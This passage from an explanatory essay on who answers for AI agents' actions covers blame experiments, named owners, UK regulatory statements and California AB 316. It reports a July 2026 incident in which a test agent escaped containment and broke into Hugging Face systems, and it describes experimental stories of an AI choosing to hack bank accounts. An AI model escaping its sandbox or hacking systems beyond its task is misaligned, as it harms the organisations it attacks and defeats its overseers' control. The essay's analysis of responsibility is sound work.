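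Workers in the management group could disagree with the AI, but a recruiting director said that his team usually followed its recommendation and that anyone who didn't had to explain why. A rule that lets people refuse is less useful if they have to justify refusing but not agreeing.

These interviews show how a job can involve answering for a decision without making it. They don't show how common this is, because the sample was small and Lee and colleagues chose the fields for contrast. The finance workers described awkward conversations with customers, but not punishment for the AI's mistakes.

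#### Blame can spread out and still land on one person

A framework in the journal *Digital Society* describes the reverse problem, a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an agent's work. This is another form of the problem of many hands, with models and tools as the hands. SmarterArticles' blog post *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) discusses the framework alongside the interviews.

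Both problems can occur in the same case. Everyone who contributed to the permit could plausibly say that their part was small, and the city could still discipline the engineer because hers is the only name on the drawings.

### Whom people blame when an AI causes harm

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments on how ordinary people assign blame. The participants were British and American, with 50 in the first experiment and about 160 in each of the others. They read a story in which an AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user named Henry, then rated how far each party had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

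The average ratings depended heavily on who had chosen to hack the bank:

| Story | User (cause / blame) | AI (cause / blame) | Developer (cause / blame) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | Not mentioned |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | Not mentioned |
| User tells the AI to hack, developer had ignored a known risk | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
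| User asks for money and leaves, developer had skipped safety tests | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |

In the last story, Henry goes grocery shopping while the AI works, although the developer expects users to supervise it. Participants still blamed him less than in the second story, which doesn't mention the developer or Henry's absence. Learning about the developer's failure apparently affected their judgment more than learning about Henry's.

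The blame assigned to Henry, the user, for a vague request also fell from 50 to 28 when the story separated the language model that planned the hack from the tool that carried it out. A long delegation chain might similarly make the person at the start seem less responsible, even if she set up the chain.

Another experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI made the vague request for money and Henry chose to hack the bank. People rated his blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same choice, so they do hold a human to a higher standard for the same act.

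Participants blamed the user most when he had chosen the crime himself, and they readily blamed a developer who had been careless. On balance, these results are evidence against the idea that the public automatically blames the nearest human.

But the stories told participants exactly what everyone had done. In a real dispute, the employee's name is on the document, while the company may hold the evidence about the developer and the settings. A moral crumple zone could still arise because an employer or a court sees only part of the evidence. Henry was also an ordinary user, without an engineer's professional duty to check.

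### Who should answer for an agent

#### One named person

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every agent to have a named owner. According to SmarterArticles, a September 2026 article in *MIT Sloan Management Review* goes further, recommending an accountable, named human for every decision. Naming someone gives investigators a person to question and gives the organisation a person who should notice trouble.

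The main objection to naming a person is the volume of work they must approve. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) discusses software teams in which agents write code and people approve it. Reviewers have limited time and attention, so they rely more on automated checks and understand less of what they formally approve. Adding more checks makes this worse. The paper concludes that organisations must either redesign how they make decisions or assign responsibility for batches of decisions or whole systems instead of individual decisions.

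This is a good argument against naming someone for every act, but it doesn't show that no one should be named. A manager can't understand 10,000 code changes, but she can understand the decision to let an agent publish code without review. It is fair to name her for that decision, just as it would be fair to name a medical director for the protocol in Utah's prescription pilot.

#### The organisation that uses the agent

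Sometimes no single approver could have kept up with an agent's actions. DeBardeleben describes a July 2026 incident in which an agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, which would have taken about 49 hours to read at ten seconds each. No human directed each step, but people at OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed. Those were the organisation's choices, and it makes more sense to ask about them than about any single action.

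*Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum [DRCF], 2026) explains how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal AI agents. The UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, which cooperate through the DRCF, issued this joint statement on 30 October. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) also set out what it expects of firms that bring these agents to market.

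The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, then set out its own expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It reminded firms that their regulatory obligations stay with both the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

Some cases remain difficult under existing rules. In April, the DRCF warned that autonomous systems blur liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

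California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and can argue that someone else was partly at fault. The law doesn't decide how to divide responsibility between the engineer's firm and the agent's developer.

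DeBardeleben objects to relying on organisational liability because it may take effect only after the damage. A lawsuit can punish a firm, but the agent doesn't take that prospect into account when it chooses an action. He proposes turning the firm's liability into controls that work beforehand, and in particular not letting the process that proposes an action be its only approver and auditor. For the permit, one such control would be comparing hashes before each upload.

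A second difficulty is that a firm can pay for a new beam and then fire the engineer, even if its own software sent the wrong drawings. Making the firm liable protects the house owner, but it doesn't ensure the firm treats its employees fairly.

#### The user, the deployer and the developer together

The developer trains and tests the model, the deployer decides what the agent can access, and the user gives it a task. The *MIT Sloan Management Review* article therefore also recommends governing the whole system, so that those who build, deploy and direct it share responsibility.

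The philosopher Luciano Floridi warns of "responsibility evaporation", in which an AI system's user, deployer and developer each bear some responsibility for a harm, but none bears enough to be held to account effectively (summarised in slides by Giessler, 2026). The user intended the goal but not the harm, the deployer configured the system but didn't choose the act, and the developer built the system without intending this behaviour.

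The answer is to divide duties between the parties rather than split the blame by percentage. In Carro and Lagnado's last story, the developer had a duty to test the AI and the user had a duty to supervise it. Each could be fully responsible for their own failure, whatever the other did. This approach is close to Thompson's advice to describe outcomes narrowly, and it lets an investigator ask whether the developer tested the AI and whether the user supervised it.

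Naming a person works only if somebody assigns the duties in advance and keeps evidence of who fulfilled them. Otherwise the injured person has to reconstruct who was responsible for what, often from records that the defendants hold. The EU proposed a directive on AI liability but has since withdrawn it, according to AIhub.

These positions are more compatible than they seem. As in Utah, an injured person should be able to claim against the organisation without first finding the individual at fault. The organisation can then seek a contribution from a developer that failed in its own duty. A named person should answer for the decisions she actually controlled.

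### When it is fair to name someone

A person can fairly answer for an agent's act only if she had four things beforehand:

- **Information.** She needs to know what the agent is about to do and why. The finance workers wanted to know which factors had led to a refusal and what would change it. The engineer needs the loads, the assumptions and a list of what changed since the last version.
- **Time.** The employer has to allow for a proper check, including on busy days. If checking a set of drawings takes three hours, an employer that allows half an hour has decided that she won't do it.
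- **A working stop control.** It has to take effect before the harm does. A button that stops the planning agent is useless if the filing agent carries on uploading. Someone should test it regularly, as they would a fire alarm.
- **Authority to refuse.** She must be able to say no without losing her job or missing a target that assumes she will say yes. If refusals require a written reason, approvals should too.

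Putting accountability first may work for a senior manager with a budget, who could respond to the risk of blame by demanding the time and tools she needs. It didn't work for the Wells Fargo manager whose superiors stopped her trial of reading affidavits.

The employer controls most of these conditions, so before it blames the person it named, it should have to show that they were in place. If they weren't, whoever withheld them should answer for that.

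In the permit case, the city can fairly question the engineer about the drawings she signed. If her firm allowed her only half an hour to check them, the firm should answer for that too, though as a licensed engineer she could have refused to sign. Questions about the smaller beam should go to the firm and to the person who approved its upload rule.
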